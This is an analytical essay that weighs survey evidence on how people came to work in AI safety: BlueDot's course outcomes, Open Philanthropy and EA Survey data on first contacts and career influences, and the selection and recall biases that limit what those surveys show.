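*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes a survey of 61 people about their next steps after AGI Safety Fundamentals. The great majority planned to seek a job, internship or fellowship, and many wanted to read more or begin or finish a degree. Only two planned to seek funding. These answers suggest that few of them saw the course as an intellectual hobby. The survey had no comparison group, and it didn't follow people up to find out how many carried out their plans.

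Participants may also learn a lot without becoming more worried. Jones thought the June 2024 course taught people about the field very well but did only an "okay, but not excellent" job of motivating them and building their skills. Some participants had not understood how serious a catastrophe could be, and some facilitators thought the course should be clearer about its focus on such risks. The first half of the course was meant to persuade people, but the course may have become better at preparing those it had already persuaded.

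### What the wider field thought of it

For *Takeaways from a survey on AI alignment resources* (2022), Daniel Filan asked people in June and July 2022 which of 24 books, courses, podcasts and other resources they had spent more than half an hour on. They rated each from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). Because of a software error, he could use ratings from only 99 people.

| Resource | Average usefulness, all respondents | Average usefulness, people trying to enter the field |
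|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, a research programme | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Conversations with researchers | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Rob Miles's videos | 2.7 | Not among those listed |
| *Superintelligence* | 2.6 | Not among those listed |

The course scored slightly higher on average than *Superintelligence*, but with so few ratings the gap could be due to chance. Many more of the 99 respondents had read the book. Dividing its total score by its average gives about 64 readers, while no more than about 28 respondents had taken the course.

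Filan also asked how likely people were to recommend each resource. People paid to do technical alignment research rated the course highest as a recommendation for newcomers, at 3.7 on a scale where 4 means a probability of at least 80%. Newcomers also gave it 3.7, and rated only a machine learning bootcamp higher, based on two ratings. The paid researchers ranked the course lower for their own use, perhaps because it teaches the basics well, but perhaps because few of them had taken it.

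Filan had no connection to the course that would explain its scores, but his own podcast was on the survey's list. He asked other people to promote the survey so that respondents wouldn't know he was running it. He warned that the sample was biased and that people who had avoided a resource might not have found it useful. The list left out the Sequences and HPMOR, so the survey can't show whether the course was more useful than Yudkowsky's writing.

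### Counting careers

BlueDot's study of the 2022 round has the best evidence about what participants went on to do. The organisers used application forms and CVs to estimate that 18 of the 342 people they accepted were already working on AI safety. About two years later, they searched for the same people online and sent them a survey. They concluded that 123 were by then working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

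BlueDot puts this at 37% of the cohort, though 123 out of 342 is 36%. It also calls these people graduates, but in 2022 it had no reliable record of who attended, so some may have stopped after a week. Calculating the percentage from everyone who received an offer is still right, because counting only those who finished would leave out the dropouts.

BlueDot then divided the 105 into two groups. Twenty had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, either because they had other plans or had made none. The other 85 had wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans. It claims that the course brought the first group into the field and helped the second group find better jobs sooner.

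The evidence for the first claim is weaker than the post's conclusion suggests. The body of the post states that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, but the conclusion states this about all 20. BlueDot based its judgement on what people had planned in January 2022 and what they said in the January 2024 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those dates, and many people who had never considered working on AI safety must have changed their minds without taking any course.

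If the course did recruit all 20, it cost BlueDot about £7,500 for each of them, or roughly $10,000. That falls between the two middle estimates for giving HPMOR to olympiad students, but those estimates are based almost entirely on guesses. If only five of the 20 owed their careers to the course, the cost rises to £30,000 each. None of these figures includes the time participants spent on the course.

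The count of jobs in AI safety may also overstate how much good they do. One LessWrong reader objected that BlueDot's original title seemed to equate working on AI safety with having an impact. Some people had worried from the start that a course about AGI would inspire participants to build it. The organisers replied that most applicants wanted to make AI safe, and later that ChatGPT had made AGI so famous that a course could hardly draw more attention to it. BlueDot now names Anthropic and DeepMind among its graduates' employers. Both build advanced AI as well as study its risks, so whether a graduate there reduces the danger depends on what they do.

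BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", a bolder claim than its earlier one and much harder to check. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an EA Forum review of such programmes, criticises BlueDot for not saying what counts as an impactful role, how many graduates it counted or what method it used. The review contrasts BlueDot with AI Safety Camp, which has far less money but commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it, including the least flattering estimate.

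The 25% is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. A quarter of 10,000 graduates would be 2,500 people, but BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* puts the number of graduates now working on making AI go well in the hundreds. BlueDot also says only a few thousand people in the world do this work. Perhaps the 25% covers only recent graduates of certain courses, or includes jobs that have little to do with AI. It shouldn't be used to estimate how many people the courses have brought into AI safety.

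### Would they have joined anyway?

When the course began, some people in the field thought that anyone serious could learn the subject by reading the original papers and essays, as they had. If they were right, the participants who later became researchers would have done so without the course.

Participants' backgrounds partly support this objection. Most people who took AGI Safety Fundamentals had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied. In a related programme that taught machine learning to students, 90% of participants had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and 66% had read a book on AI safety, according to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. So the courses don't really replace books, because they depend on books, or something like them, to interest people enough to apply.

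In the same programme, 29% had already completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group. If one of these people became a researcher, both programmes could count them as a success, so adding up the graduates that different programmes claim would overstate how many people they brought into the field.

The organisers mostly accept that their applicants were already interested. One conceded that they would therefore never know which steps people took because of the course. But they argue that people make little progress on interest alone. Before 2021, people could spend months or years reading blog posts at random, unable to tell an important paper from a half-formed idea. One participant expected that without the course they would have spent another year or two reading technical papers occasionally and choosing them less well.

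Recruiting people into AI safety matters much more than saving them a year. Suppose the course brought the 85 people who already wanted to work in the field into it six months early. That would add about 42 years of work. If it also recruited 20 others who each stayed for ten years, they would add 200. If only five of those 20 joined because of the course, they would add 50, and speeding up the rest would matter almost as much. The course's value therefore depends heavily on about 20 people, and on BlueDot's guess about what they would have done without it.

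BlueDot could better estimate the course's effect by following the people it turned away. In 2022 it made no offer to 108 applicants, and it could have searched for them online as it did for participants. If 30% of them were working on AI safety by 2024, the 36% among those who won places would look much less impressive. The comparison wouldn't be entirely fair, since the organisers presumably gave places to the stronger candidates. But BlueDot could choose among borderline applicants by lottery and check two years later whether the winners were more likely to have joined the field.

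## How did people now working on AI safety first meet the subject?

People in AI safety seem to have met its ideas through a friend or acquaintance more often than through any particular book, although most were not introduced by someone they knew. The best evidence is a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in 2020. Not all of its respondents worked on AI, and the question was about effective altruism and related ideas rather than AI risk. Many people met effective altruism and AI risk at different times, so the results can leave out a text that introduced someone to AI risk.

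### Who took the 2020 survey

*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes its 217 respondents. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel worked on Open Philanthropy's grants for building the effective altruism community, and they wanted to know which books, groups and organisations were worth paying for. They asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to name people with unusually promising careers in work on the long-term future. The rough test was whether the adviser would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep that person in the field.

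Rose and Zabel sent 242 invitations, and about 90% of the people they invited replied. This is a high rate for a questionnaire that probably took three hours, even with a $200 payment. But it doesn't make the respondents typical, because Rose and Zabel mostly picked people who knew effective altruism, or somebody in the community, well enough not to find the questions odd. They probably would not have invited a machine learning researcher who took up safety after reading a technical paper and had never met an effective altruist. Some of the advisers also worked at organisations that appeared in the survey, and six respondents worked at Open Philanthropy or were close to it.

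Many respondents worked on AI or planned to, but others had chosen biosecurity or community-building, and a large group hadn't decided what to work on. Rose found that 44% of respondents had taken their first degree at one of 15 top-ranked universities, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey, a much larger survey of the whole effective altruism movement. The published data on first contacts group all 217 respondents together, whatever they worked on.

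### Crediting the novel or the friend

Respondents wrote a paragraph or two about how they came to their work, then described how they "first learned about EA/EA-adjacent ideas". The definition they saw included work on global catastrophic risks and the rationalist community's ideas about improving the world, so someone who had found LessWrong or read Bostrom counted even if they hadn't yet heard of effective altruism.

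Rose read the stories and gave each one a tag for its source, such as "personal contact" or "school class". About 15% got two or three tags, because the person couldn't remember what came first or had found two things independently around the same time. A few stories were too vague to classify.

Reading respondents' life stories gives a fuller picture than counting ticks on a list, but someone has to decide which influences to credit. Suppose a friend mentions HPMOR, and the respondent loves it, reads the whole novel and starts spending a lot of time on LessWrong. In such cases Rose credited the novel, and gave the friend credit only for contributing a lot to the experience, for example through long conversations. Open Philanthropy explained the intuition in a footnote: anyone could have played the friend's part, but nothing else could have replaced HPMOR. Rose conceded in the same footnote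 that the distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent".

This rule favours books over the people who recommend them. If twenty friends each recommend HPMOR to a different student, the novel is credited with twenty first contacts and the friends with none. But the students may not have found the novel without their friends, who may have had nothing else as persuasive to offer.

Rose also recorded whether a personal contact had played any part, and found one in 79 of the 217 cases, or 36%. Roughly 26% of cases had the personal contact tag, meaning that a friend, partner or relative was the main introduction. In another 10%, or about 22 cases, a personal contact played a smaller part, such as recommending the source that was credited.

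Even on the broader count, 64% of respondents had no help from anyone they knew. Not all of them found the subject through reading, though. Rose counted only one-to-one relationships as personal contacts, so the 64% could include a student who happened to attend a university group's talk.

### How they found the ideas

Personal contact was the most common tag, but no one person had introduced more than two respondents to the subject, so a few charismatic people probably did not do most of the recruiting.

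Bostrom's work had introduced fewer respondents to AI safety than Rose expected. School and university classes, mostly in philosophy, had introduced about nine of the 217 (4%). Bostrom's work had introduced fewer than that, so at most about eight, and Slate Star Codex also ranked below classes. With numbers this small, a few different answers would change the order. LessWrong and HPMOR had each introduced a somewhat larger share of these respondents than of people in the EA Survey of the same year.

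Some people first met Bostrom's argument through a blog rather than his book, so a count of people who came through his own writing leaves them out. The blog, Wait But Why, ran a post on superintelligence that drew on his work and that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and several respondents named the blog as their introduction. It had introduced half as many people as Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks its members to pledge part of their income to charity.

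The median respondent was 20 when they first encountered the ideas, and 27% were 18 or younger. When Rose asked what age would have been best for them, the average answer was 16. But everyone who answered had stayed with these ideas, and a teenager who was put off by them at 14 would not have been in the sample. This limits how far the answers support sending novels to olympiad winners.

The median year of first contact was 2015. Rose had asked the advisers for people whose careers had started to look much more promising since mid-2017, and such people seem to have taken two to four years to get noticed. The survey therefore mostly covers people who first met the subject when HPMOR had just ended and *Superintelligence* was new. If Bostrom's book was ever a common introduction, it should have been common among them.

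### Hearing about the movement before AI risk

The wording of the question probably explains part of Bostrom's low score. Someone who heard a talk on effective altruism at 18 and read *Superintelligence* at 20 would have named the talk, even if it never mentioned AI.

Nonlinear interviewed eleven researchers for *How to become an AI safety researcher*. All of them knew about effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in one of them. Three credited *Superintelligence*, and their stories suggest that these were Alex Turner, Stephen Casper and Scott Emmons. Turner had already read HPMOR. Casper had been interested in effective altruism since high school and had joined his university's club before Bostrom's book turned him from biology to machine learning. In Rose's survey, the book would not have counted as the first contact for either of them. It might have for Emmons,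 who read it after an ethics course introduced him to Peter Singer, but he was also reading 80,000 Hours, a website that gives career advice to people who want to do good.

By a rough count, eight of the eleven first met AI risk, or ideas close to it, by reading. Four of them (Turner, Casper, Emmons and Ramana Kumar) started with a text covered earlier. Kumar read the Sequences when LessWrong was new. Justin Shovelain was reading Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list around 2003, and William Saunders read a lot of early rationalist and effective altruist writing at university. Ethan Perez was looking for a useful way to apply his mathematics and found 80,000 Hours.

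Ondrej Bajgar took much longer to start worrying after reading about AI, and years passed before anything persuaded him to work on safety. As a mathematics student, he read Wait But Why's article on AI, which convinced him that AI would be enormously important. He taught himself machine learning and got a job at IBM. He attended the big AI conferences for work, and only then began to worry that the field was moving quickly and ignoring the long-term effects.

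Two of the others came to the subject through a person or an institution. Vael Gates, a doctoral student in neuroscience at Berkeley, learned about it from an AI safety research centre there, which they found through an interest in computational models of the mind. Dan Hendrycks went into AI in his first year at university on the advice of Bastian Stern, who later joined Open Philanthropy and checked the data for Rose's survey. John Wentworth already knew about AI safety at university, but he doesn't say how he heard of it.

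Nonlinear warned that the eleven were not a random sample. Its short summaries also leave things out. The summary of Turner's route, for example, omits the Sequences.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* collects more stories of this kind. Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), asked people who seemed to be doing valuable work how they had come to do it, and Claude summarised their answers. Several of these people also met effective altruism before they took an interest in AI safety. Catherine found 80,000 Hours by searching the internet for career advice before university, and later became interested in AI safety by arguing about it with friends from Oxford's effective altruism group. Aric found GiveWell in his late teens by searching for the most effective charities, but was not persuaded that AI safety was a big deal until he attended a workshop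 in 2022.

Ryan read HPMOR and LessWrong in high school, but he didn't expect AGI any time soon. He came across the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020, grew more concerned after reading Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course. He now helps to lead MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. A survey would record HPMOR as his first contact, but later reading and a course also helped to bring him into the field.

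Two others had worried about AI, or at least taken it seriously, before they met anyone who worked on it. Adam knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. Max became convinced in high school that human-level AI was coming, but didn't know that anyone was trying to make it go well. Neither needed a book to convince him that AI mattered, but both lacked contact with people in the field, which Adam found in a reading group at Harvard and Max found through other students.

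### What the larger surveys add

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey. Respondents choose one answer to "Where did you first hear about Effective Altruism?", so someone whose friend recommended a book must decide which to credit. *EAS2020 How People Get Involved in EA* reports that 16% of the 1,912 people who answered in 2020 chose a personal contact, more than chose any other source. *EA Survey 2022* puts the share at 22.6%. In the 2024 edition it was 17.9%, still just ahead of 80,000 Hours at 15.8%, while books, articles and blog posts together accounted for 12.7%.

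The long texts about AI hardly appear in the 2024 answers. Of 111 people who named a book as their introduction, about 33 chose *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism, and five chose the novel HPMOR. More people mentioned HPMOR after choosing LessWrong, a separate option. Bostrom wasn't among the five most named authors, so at most about six people named him.

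The effective altruism survey covers a movement that also works on poverty and animal welfare. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports 2024 results on causes from roughly 1,850 people. Earlier editions suggested that about 60% of those who put the long-term future first had previously favoured another cause. For many of them, hearing about effective altruism was probably not what made them care about AI. The first-contact results compare men with women, and newer members with older ones, but don't separate people who work on AI safety. Rethink Priorities accepts requests for further analysis, which could include that comparison.

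The closest substitute is data on the most committed members, who may organise a local group or work for an effective altruist organisation. In 2024, 19.9% of highly engaged respondents had first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact, compared with 15.6% of the rest. Another 13.9% of highly engaged respondents had first heard of it from 80,000 Hours, compared with 18.2% of the rest. Friends may be better at getting people involved, or having friends in the movement may keep people involved.

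These results also depend on how people find the survey. In 2024, 14.6% of respondents had reached it through Astral Codex Ten, the blog that Scott Alexander started after Slate Star Codex. The blog had introduced 8.4% of all respondents to effective altruism, but only 4.6% when those who reached the survey through it were excluded. The share for 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5% after a similar correction. HPMOR may likewise have brought in a smaller share of people in AI safety than of people who answer LessWrong's own surveys.

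### Do newer arrivals come by different routes?

The ways people first come to effective altruism have clearly changed over time. In the 2014 EA Survey, LessWrong was the most common introduction, named by 39.1% of respondents. By 2024 its share had fallen below 10%. Over the same period, the share introduced through 80,000 Hours grew from between 3% and 5% to almost 16%, and the share introduced through local and university groups grew from about 3% to 8%. The early surveys were smaller and may have reached a different mix of people, but the 2024 survey alone shows a similar pattern. Members who joined long ago were more likely to have come through LessWrong. Among the most recent arrivals, 24.6% had come through 80,000 Hours and about 9% through a book, article or blog post.

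Podcasts introduced 15.2% of the people who joined in 2020, largely because of interviews on Sam Harris's show, but they were less important for the newest members. Introductions through personal contacts rose for several years and then fell between 2022 and 2024.

AI safety has probably changed even more, because so many people in it are new. Roughly 400 people worked on it full-time in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. If both estimates are right, at least 700 of the 1,100, or nearly two thirds, arrived in those three years. The typical respondent to Open Philanthropy's survey first encountered these ideas in 2015, before BlueDot's course or ChatGPT existed. The answers are useful evidence of how an earlier generation entered the field, but a poor guide to how most people now in it did.

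80,000 Hours has also shifted its focus since many of these people found it. It now concentrates on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, so new readers are more likely to encounter effective altruism and AI risk at the same time. Those who do might give the same answer to Rose's question as to a question about AI risk.

### What nobody has asked

Training programmes could ask recent arrivals about this when they join. MATS and ARENA, a London programme that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety, both publish detailed reports, but these concentrate on what people gain from taking part. ARENA had 29 participants in January and February 2026, and 26 in May and June. It judges itself on the quality of its recruits, the skills they learn, their links with the AI safety community and their progress towards a career, but not on how they first heard that AI might be dangerous.

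Recruitment can also obscure how people first met the subject. MATS has aimed some of its advertising at student groups for AI safety, whose members presumably already know about AI risk. An applicant who writes that they came through a student group may only mean they heard about MATS there. The group might have introduced them to AI risk, or they might have joined it after reading *Superintelligence*.

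AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed a more relevant group. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report on about 125 alignment researchers, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. But AE Studio asked about their background, personality and opinions on research, not about how they first met the subject. It also recruited nearly all of them through LessWrong, which would have distorted the answers to that question. One person who gave up partway through the survey expected the sample to be mostly junior people with little funding. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work.

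*Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* announced a questionnaire that asked people already engaged with AI safety for their "first exposure point" and their impression of the subject at the time. The organisers hoped to compare those first impressions with the arguments people now found convincing. They expected about 100 replies from the EA Forum, a Facebook group and similar places, but no results seem to have followed.

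So no survey here samples the whole field. Such a survey would need a random sample from a list of people employed in AI safety, including those at companies and universities who have nothing to do with effective altruism. Its question would also have to be about AI risk itself. In the table, the figures for Nonlinear's interviews come from the rough count above, and the shares for people include only personal contacts unless stated otherwise.

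| Survey | Population | Question | Share for long texts | Share for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 217 invited people with promising careers, not all in AI | How they first learned about effective altruism or related ideas | Under 4% for Bostrom's work; LessWrong and HPMOR somewhat above their shares in the EA Survey | About 26%, or 36% if a personal contact played any part |
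| EA Survey, 2020 | 1,912 people in effective altruism | Where they first heard of effective altruism | Not separated from shorter writing | 16% |
| EA Survey, 2022 | People in effective altruism | Same | 13.1% for all books, articles and blog posts | 22.6% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | People in effective altruism | Same | 12.7% for all books, articles and blog posts | 17.9% |
| Nonlinear's interviews | 11 AI safety researchers, not chosen at random | How they came into the field | 4 of 11 | 2 of 11, including a research centre |
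| AE Studio's survey | About 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong | None on first contact | – | – |

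## What do they say changed their careers, and does that show cause?

In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked people in AI safety and related fields what had most shaped their careers. More of them named a university group or 80,000 Hours than any writer. Among writers, Yudkowsky was named most often, with Bostrom some way behind. The funder had run a similar survey in 2020, and it published the 2023 figures in 2026 under its new name, Coefficient Giving.

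The answers are a good record of what people credit for their careers, but they are weaker evidence of cause, because someone who sincerely credits a book might have ended up in the same job without it.

### Sharing out the credit in 2020

The 217 people in the 2020 survey first thought back over their lives since they became teenagers and listed whatever had made them likely to do more good than siblings or classmates with similar abilities. Most then chose the four things that had mattered most. Later they rated 34 organisations, texts and meeting places connected with effective altruism, and picked the three that had helped them most. A rating of "slightly helped" was worth one point, "helped" three and "helped a lot" ten, and anything that had held them back got negative points.

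Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* gives written works 20% to 30% of the credit that went to the 34 items, organisations 60% to 70%, and groups and forums the rest. When the count also included people respondents had dealt with directly, the share for written works fell to about 15%.

The texts' share fell because the wider count includes individuals, not because the texts did worse. On that count, organisations got about 40% of the credit, individuals 30%, texts 15% and groups 10%. Without the individuals, texts have 15 of the remaining 65 points, or 23%, which is inside the original range. The share falls again, to about 6%, or roughly 50 of 867 mentions, if we count everything respondents listed. This is because about 62% of their top factors were things like a supportive family, an open mind or the effective altruism community in general. The same survey can therefore support figures from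 6% to 30%, depending on which factors we count.

The organisations' share also includes some reading. 80,000 Hours counts as an organisation, but it reaches many people through the articles on its website, so someone who spent a month reading them would have added to that share.

Bostrom's, Yudkowsky's and Peter Singer's works each scored highly on most of the measures, about as well as 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. LessWrong scored slightly lower, but respondents had to rate it separately from Yudkowsky's writing.

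The best-rated items got about 40 times as many points as the worst, and no item got more than a tenth of the total. Before the survey, Rose had thought a few efforts might matter more than 100 times as much as the others. The scoring may partly explain why the results were more even than that, because a respondent who owed everything to one book could give it only ten times as many points as something that had helped slightly.

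Ten of the 34 items had links to the rationalist community, and respondents were generally more likely to dislike these and to feel that they had done harm. Some of the ten still had high scores overall, so a text can put off some readers and be very important to others.

### Four influences each

The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and people early in their careers who seemed promising. They named the four influences that had mattered most to their current path, without seeing a list of options. Asya published a table of the most common answers, sorted by hand into somewhat subjective categories. The answers most relevant to reading are below.

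| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
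| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

In a sample of this size, luck affects the figures. If the respondents were a random sample from a much larger group, the 95% confidence interval for a share *p* among *n* people would be roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For Yudkowsky's writing, *p* is 37/329, or 0.112, and *n* is 329. The margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 7.8% to 14.7%. On the same assumption, Yudkowsky's lead over Bostrom is too large to be luck, but MacAskill's could easily be luck. The formula accounts only for chance in a random draw, and Open Philanthropy did not choose these people at random.

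Adding the shares in the table together could also count the same person more than once, because each respondent could name four influences. Someone who named Yudkowsky, for example, may also have named Bostrom and Alexander. The six writers have 101 mentions between them. The share of respondents who credited at least one of the six could be anything from 11%, if all the mentions came from the 37 people who named Yudkowsky, to 31%, if each mention came from a different person. The published table doesn't show the overlap. LessWrong's 12 mentions also appear in Asya's total for Lightcone, the organisation that runs the site, so adding those two lines would count the same answers twice.

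"University group" is a vague category because such groups run talks, retreats, dinners and reading courses. Adam Kaufman, who now works at the research organisation Redwood Research, joined the AI Safety Fundamentals reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club and made most of his close friends there. When Asya asked what had mattered most, he credited the club and the people in it, and imagined that without it he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. In the 2023 count, an answer like his would fall under university groups. The separate line for the course covers only the online version, so its five mentions probably understate the curriculum's influence.

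The 2020 survey had the same problem. Rose counted 66 groups, a few of which focused on a single topic, including a reading group on AI safety. Kaufman's answer suggests that the reading may not be the only cause either, since some people join for the course but stay because of friends.

### Hobbhahn and Kidd

In 2015, during Marius Hobbhahn's first week at university, someone handed him *Superintelligence*. He studied cognitive science and took a computer science degree alongside it. He then did a master's and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. In 2022 a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let him do some research on the side. He paused the doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

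Hobbhahn didn't mention the book when Asya asked him what had mattered most, although this account, from Claude's summary, makes it look like the beginning of everything. He talked about people he looked up to who already took AI safety seriously, and the grants, which eased his worries about money and a stable career. He also said that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

Under the rule Rose used for first contacts in 2020, *Superintelligence* would probably have got credit for introducing him, but it would get none in a count of top influences. The book may have been only the first of many things that could have interested him, or it may have influenced him so long ago that he no longer thinks of it. Something persuaded him to study machine learning years before he had a grant. In his own answer he credits people rather than Bostrom, though one of those people may have given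 him the book.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, who read HPMOR at school but took near-term AGI seriously only years later, ranked seven influences on his career. He put his university's effective altruism group first and *The Precipice*, which convinced him that AI was the most pressing danger, second. Icecone, a 2022 workshop that brought him from Australia to California, came third. HPMOR came fourth because it introduced him to LessWrong, the Sequences and the idea of "heroic responsibility".

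So HPMOR, in fourth place, would appear on a list of Kidd's top four influences but not his top three, and the 2020 survey used lists of both lengths. A top-four list also doesn't show how much each influence mattered. The novel may have mattered more than fourth place suggests if it gave Kidd the habits that later made *The Precipice* convincing, or less if he would have joined the university group and read Ord's book anyway.

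He also completed the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, which isn't among the seven. A MATS reading group came fifth because it introduced him to several researchers' ideas and led to a research place in Berkeley.

Asya chose these stories to give a sense of the evidence and calls them cherry-picked to some extent. They help show how a survey can miss a book's role, but they can't show how often that happens.

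### Would they have come anyway?

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* argues that AI safety would not have grown nearly as much without deliberate efforts to build the field. As evidence, it cites Coefficient Giving's finding that over 60% of respondents credited a specific project. 80,000 Hours, which came second in the 2023 survey, may be right about the growth, but respondents crediting a project doesn't establish that the field would have grown less without it.

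Suppose that 40% of the 37 people who named Yudkowsky would be working on something unrelated if he had never written anything. Suppose also that only 10% of the 82 who named a university group would be doing unrelated work without it, because most of the 82 were already looking for people interested in AI risk. Yudkowsky's writing would then have brought in about 15 people and the groups about 8, even though more than twice as many people named a group.

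If the two percentages are swapped, Yudkowsky's writing brought in about 4 people and the groups 33. The survey is equally consistent with both cases. Respondents mentioned groups 2.2 times as often as Yudkowsky, so groups brought in more people unless the share who would otherwise have stayed away was more than 2.2 times as high among those who named him. Nobody has measured either share, but the share for Yudkowsky was probably highest among his earliest readers, who had few other ways to hear the argument.

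Some people would have entered the field anyway, only later. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guessed that friends at Oxford led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Julian Hazell, a colleague there, credited a grant and a fellowship with a faster start, but would probably have found a way into the field regardless. Either of them could fairly list these among their top four influences, so the totals don't show whether an influence sped someone up by six months or determined their whole career.

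Other careers depended on several things. Neel Nanda, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, read HPMOR at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He later went to a summer camp, joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge and had a call with 80,000 Hours. He still expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at a trading firm, but chose a year of AI safety internships instead.

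Even someone who knew exactly what each influence had done could not turn those effects into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose Nanda would have become a trader if either the novel or the call had been missing. Each was then necessary, so adding their effects together counts one recruit twice. Now suppose a student reads two books, either of which would have been persuasive alone. Taking away one book changes nothing, so each seems to have had no effect, but taking away both loses the student.

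The selection effect is easiest to see in the university groups. Rose found that a fair number of respondents had founded or organised the groups they credited, and Kidd had also helped to organise his. People who set up a group usually care about its subject already. But some respondents said that running the group had drawn them in further, so the influence may have gone both ways.

The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard got 40% to 55% of the credit that went to groups. They may have been unusually good, but those universities also admit many students who would have impressed Open Philanthropy's advisers whatever clubs they joined, and Oxford students had Bostrom's institute nearby.

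### Readers who aren't in the survey

Rose describes the 2020 data as mostly about success stories. The survey reached few people who had started moving towards this kind of work and then turned away, and nobody whom the ideas had put off completely. The complaints about rationalist texts and organisations therefore came from people who had stayed despite them.

In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a member of a local effective altruism group describes hearing about AI risk there and not finding it convincing. The writer liked the movement but found this part of it weird, and felt anxious enough to invent excuses for ignoring it. Reading *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* did not settle the matter. Such a survey would probably miss this person, so Bostrom's 12 mentions would stay the same even if many of his readers reacted this way.

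Rethink Priorities' *Engagement* uses an imaginary trait to explain the problem. If surveys find that "jazzy" people are unusually committed to effective altruism, being jazzy might make people more committed, in which case the movement should recruit more of them. Or jazzy people who lose interest might stop answering surveys, while others keep answering whether they are committed or not. The only way to tell which explanation is right is to find out who left. Rethink Priorities has some evidence that people leave at different rates depending on what introduced them to the movement, so counting those who remain could make one route look more effective than another that brought in just as many people.

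The missing people also make it harder to measure harm. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 57.5% of respondents chose "None of the above" from a list of things that might have damaged their involvement in the movement. That is reassuring about the people who answered, but anyone whose involvement had ended was much less likely to see the question.

People don't list the blogs that failed to interest them, so texts are missing from the answers as well as readers. Asya warns that a few writers and video makers have had enormous influence and most should expect very little, whereas an event or programme can do some good without being exceptional. Yudkowsky's 37 mentions reflect well on his writing but give little reason to expect the next long novel about reasoning to have the same influence.

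The funder also selected survey respondents whose careers it thought valuable. A commenter on Asya's post suggested that efforts to recruit people worried about AI had led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies count, the commenter thought, such efforts have probably done more harm than good. Someone replied that the efforts should then also get credit for the whole movement that worries about catastrophe, without which the world would face the same risks with less awareness of them. The surveys can't resolve this, because people whom a book led into harmful work were unlikely to be invited.

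### Who asked, and what people remembered

The three most common answers in 2023 were university groups, 80,000 Hours and the conferences run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. Coefficient Giving was funding all three. Asya reports that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Coefficient Giving funds so many of the field's programmes that anyone helped by a programme was likely to have been helped by one it funded.

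The funder does have a reason to want accurate answers, since it uses them to decide on grants and would waste money if they were wrong. But Asya wrote the post to persuade people to work on such programmes. Asya also admits that respondents may have thought of things Coefficient Giving had paid for because they knew who was asking, and that some came from organisations that do this work.

How much that matters depends on how many respondents came from each organisation. Suppose university groups had supplied 100 of the 329 respondents, and half of them named a group. With the published overall figure of 25%, only 32 of the other 229 respondents, or 14%, would have named one. Coefficient Giving could check this by publishing separate results for each source of respondents.

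The larger surveys of effective altruists face a similar problem. According to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, 465 people, or 22.6% of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey, had followed a link from 80,000 Hours. Researchers often give less weight to answers from over-represented groups, but Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that nobody knows how much each group is under-represented, so the best available check is to see how far the results change under different assumptions. Samples are worse still when participants recruit one another. *Survey design and implementation; analysis of survey data*, a set of notes on survey methods, warns that such samples are not even close to random.

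Respondents also had to remember events from as far back as their early teens. Someone who now works on AI safety may see an old book as the start of their path there because that makes a coherent story. A researcher may also prefer to credit Bostrom's book rather than a Harry Potter fan novel, especially when a funder is asking and can see their name, as it could in 2020.

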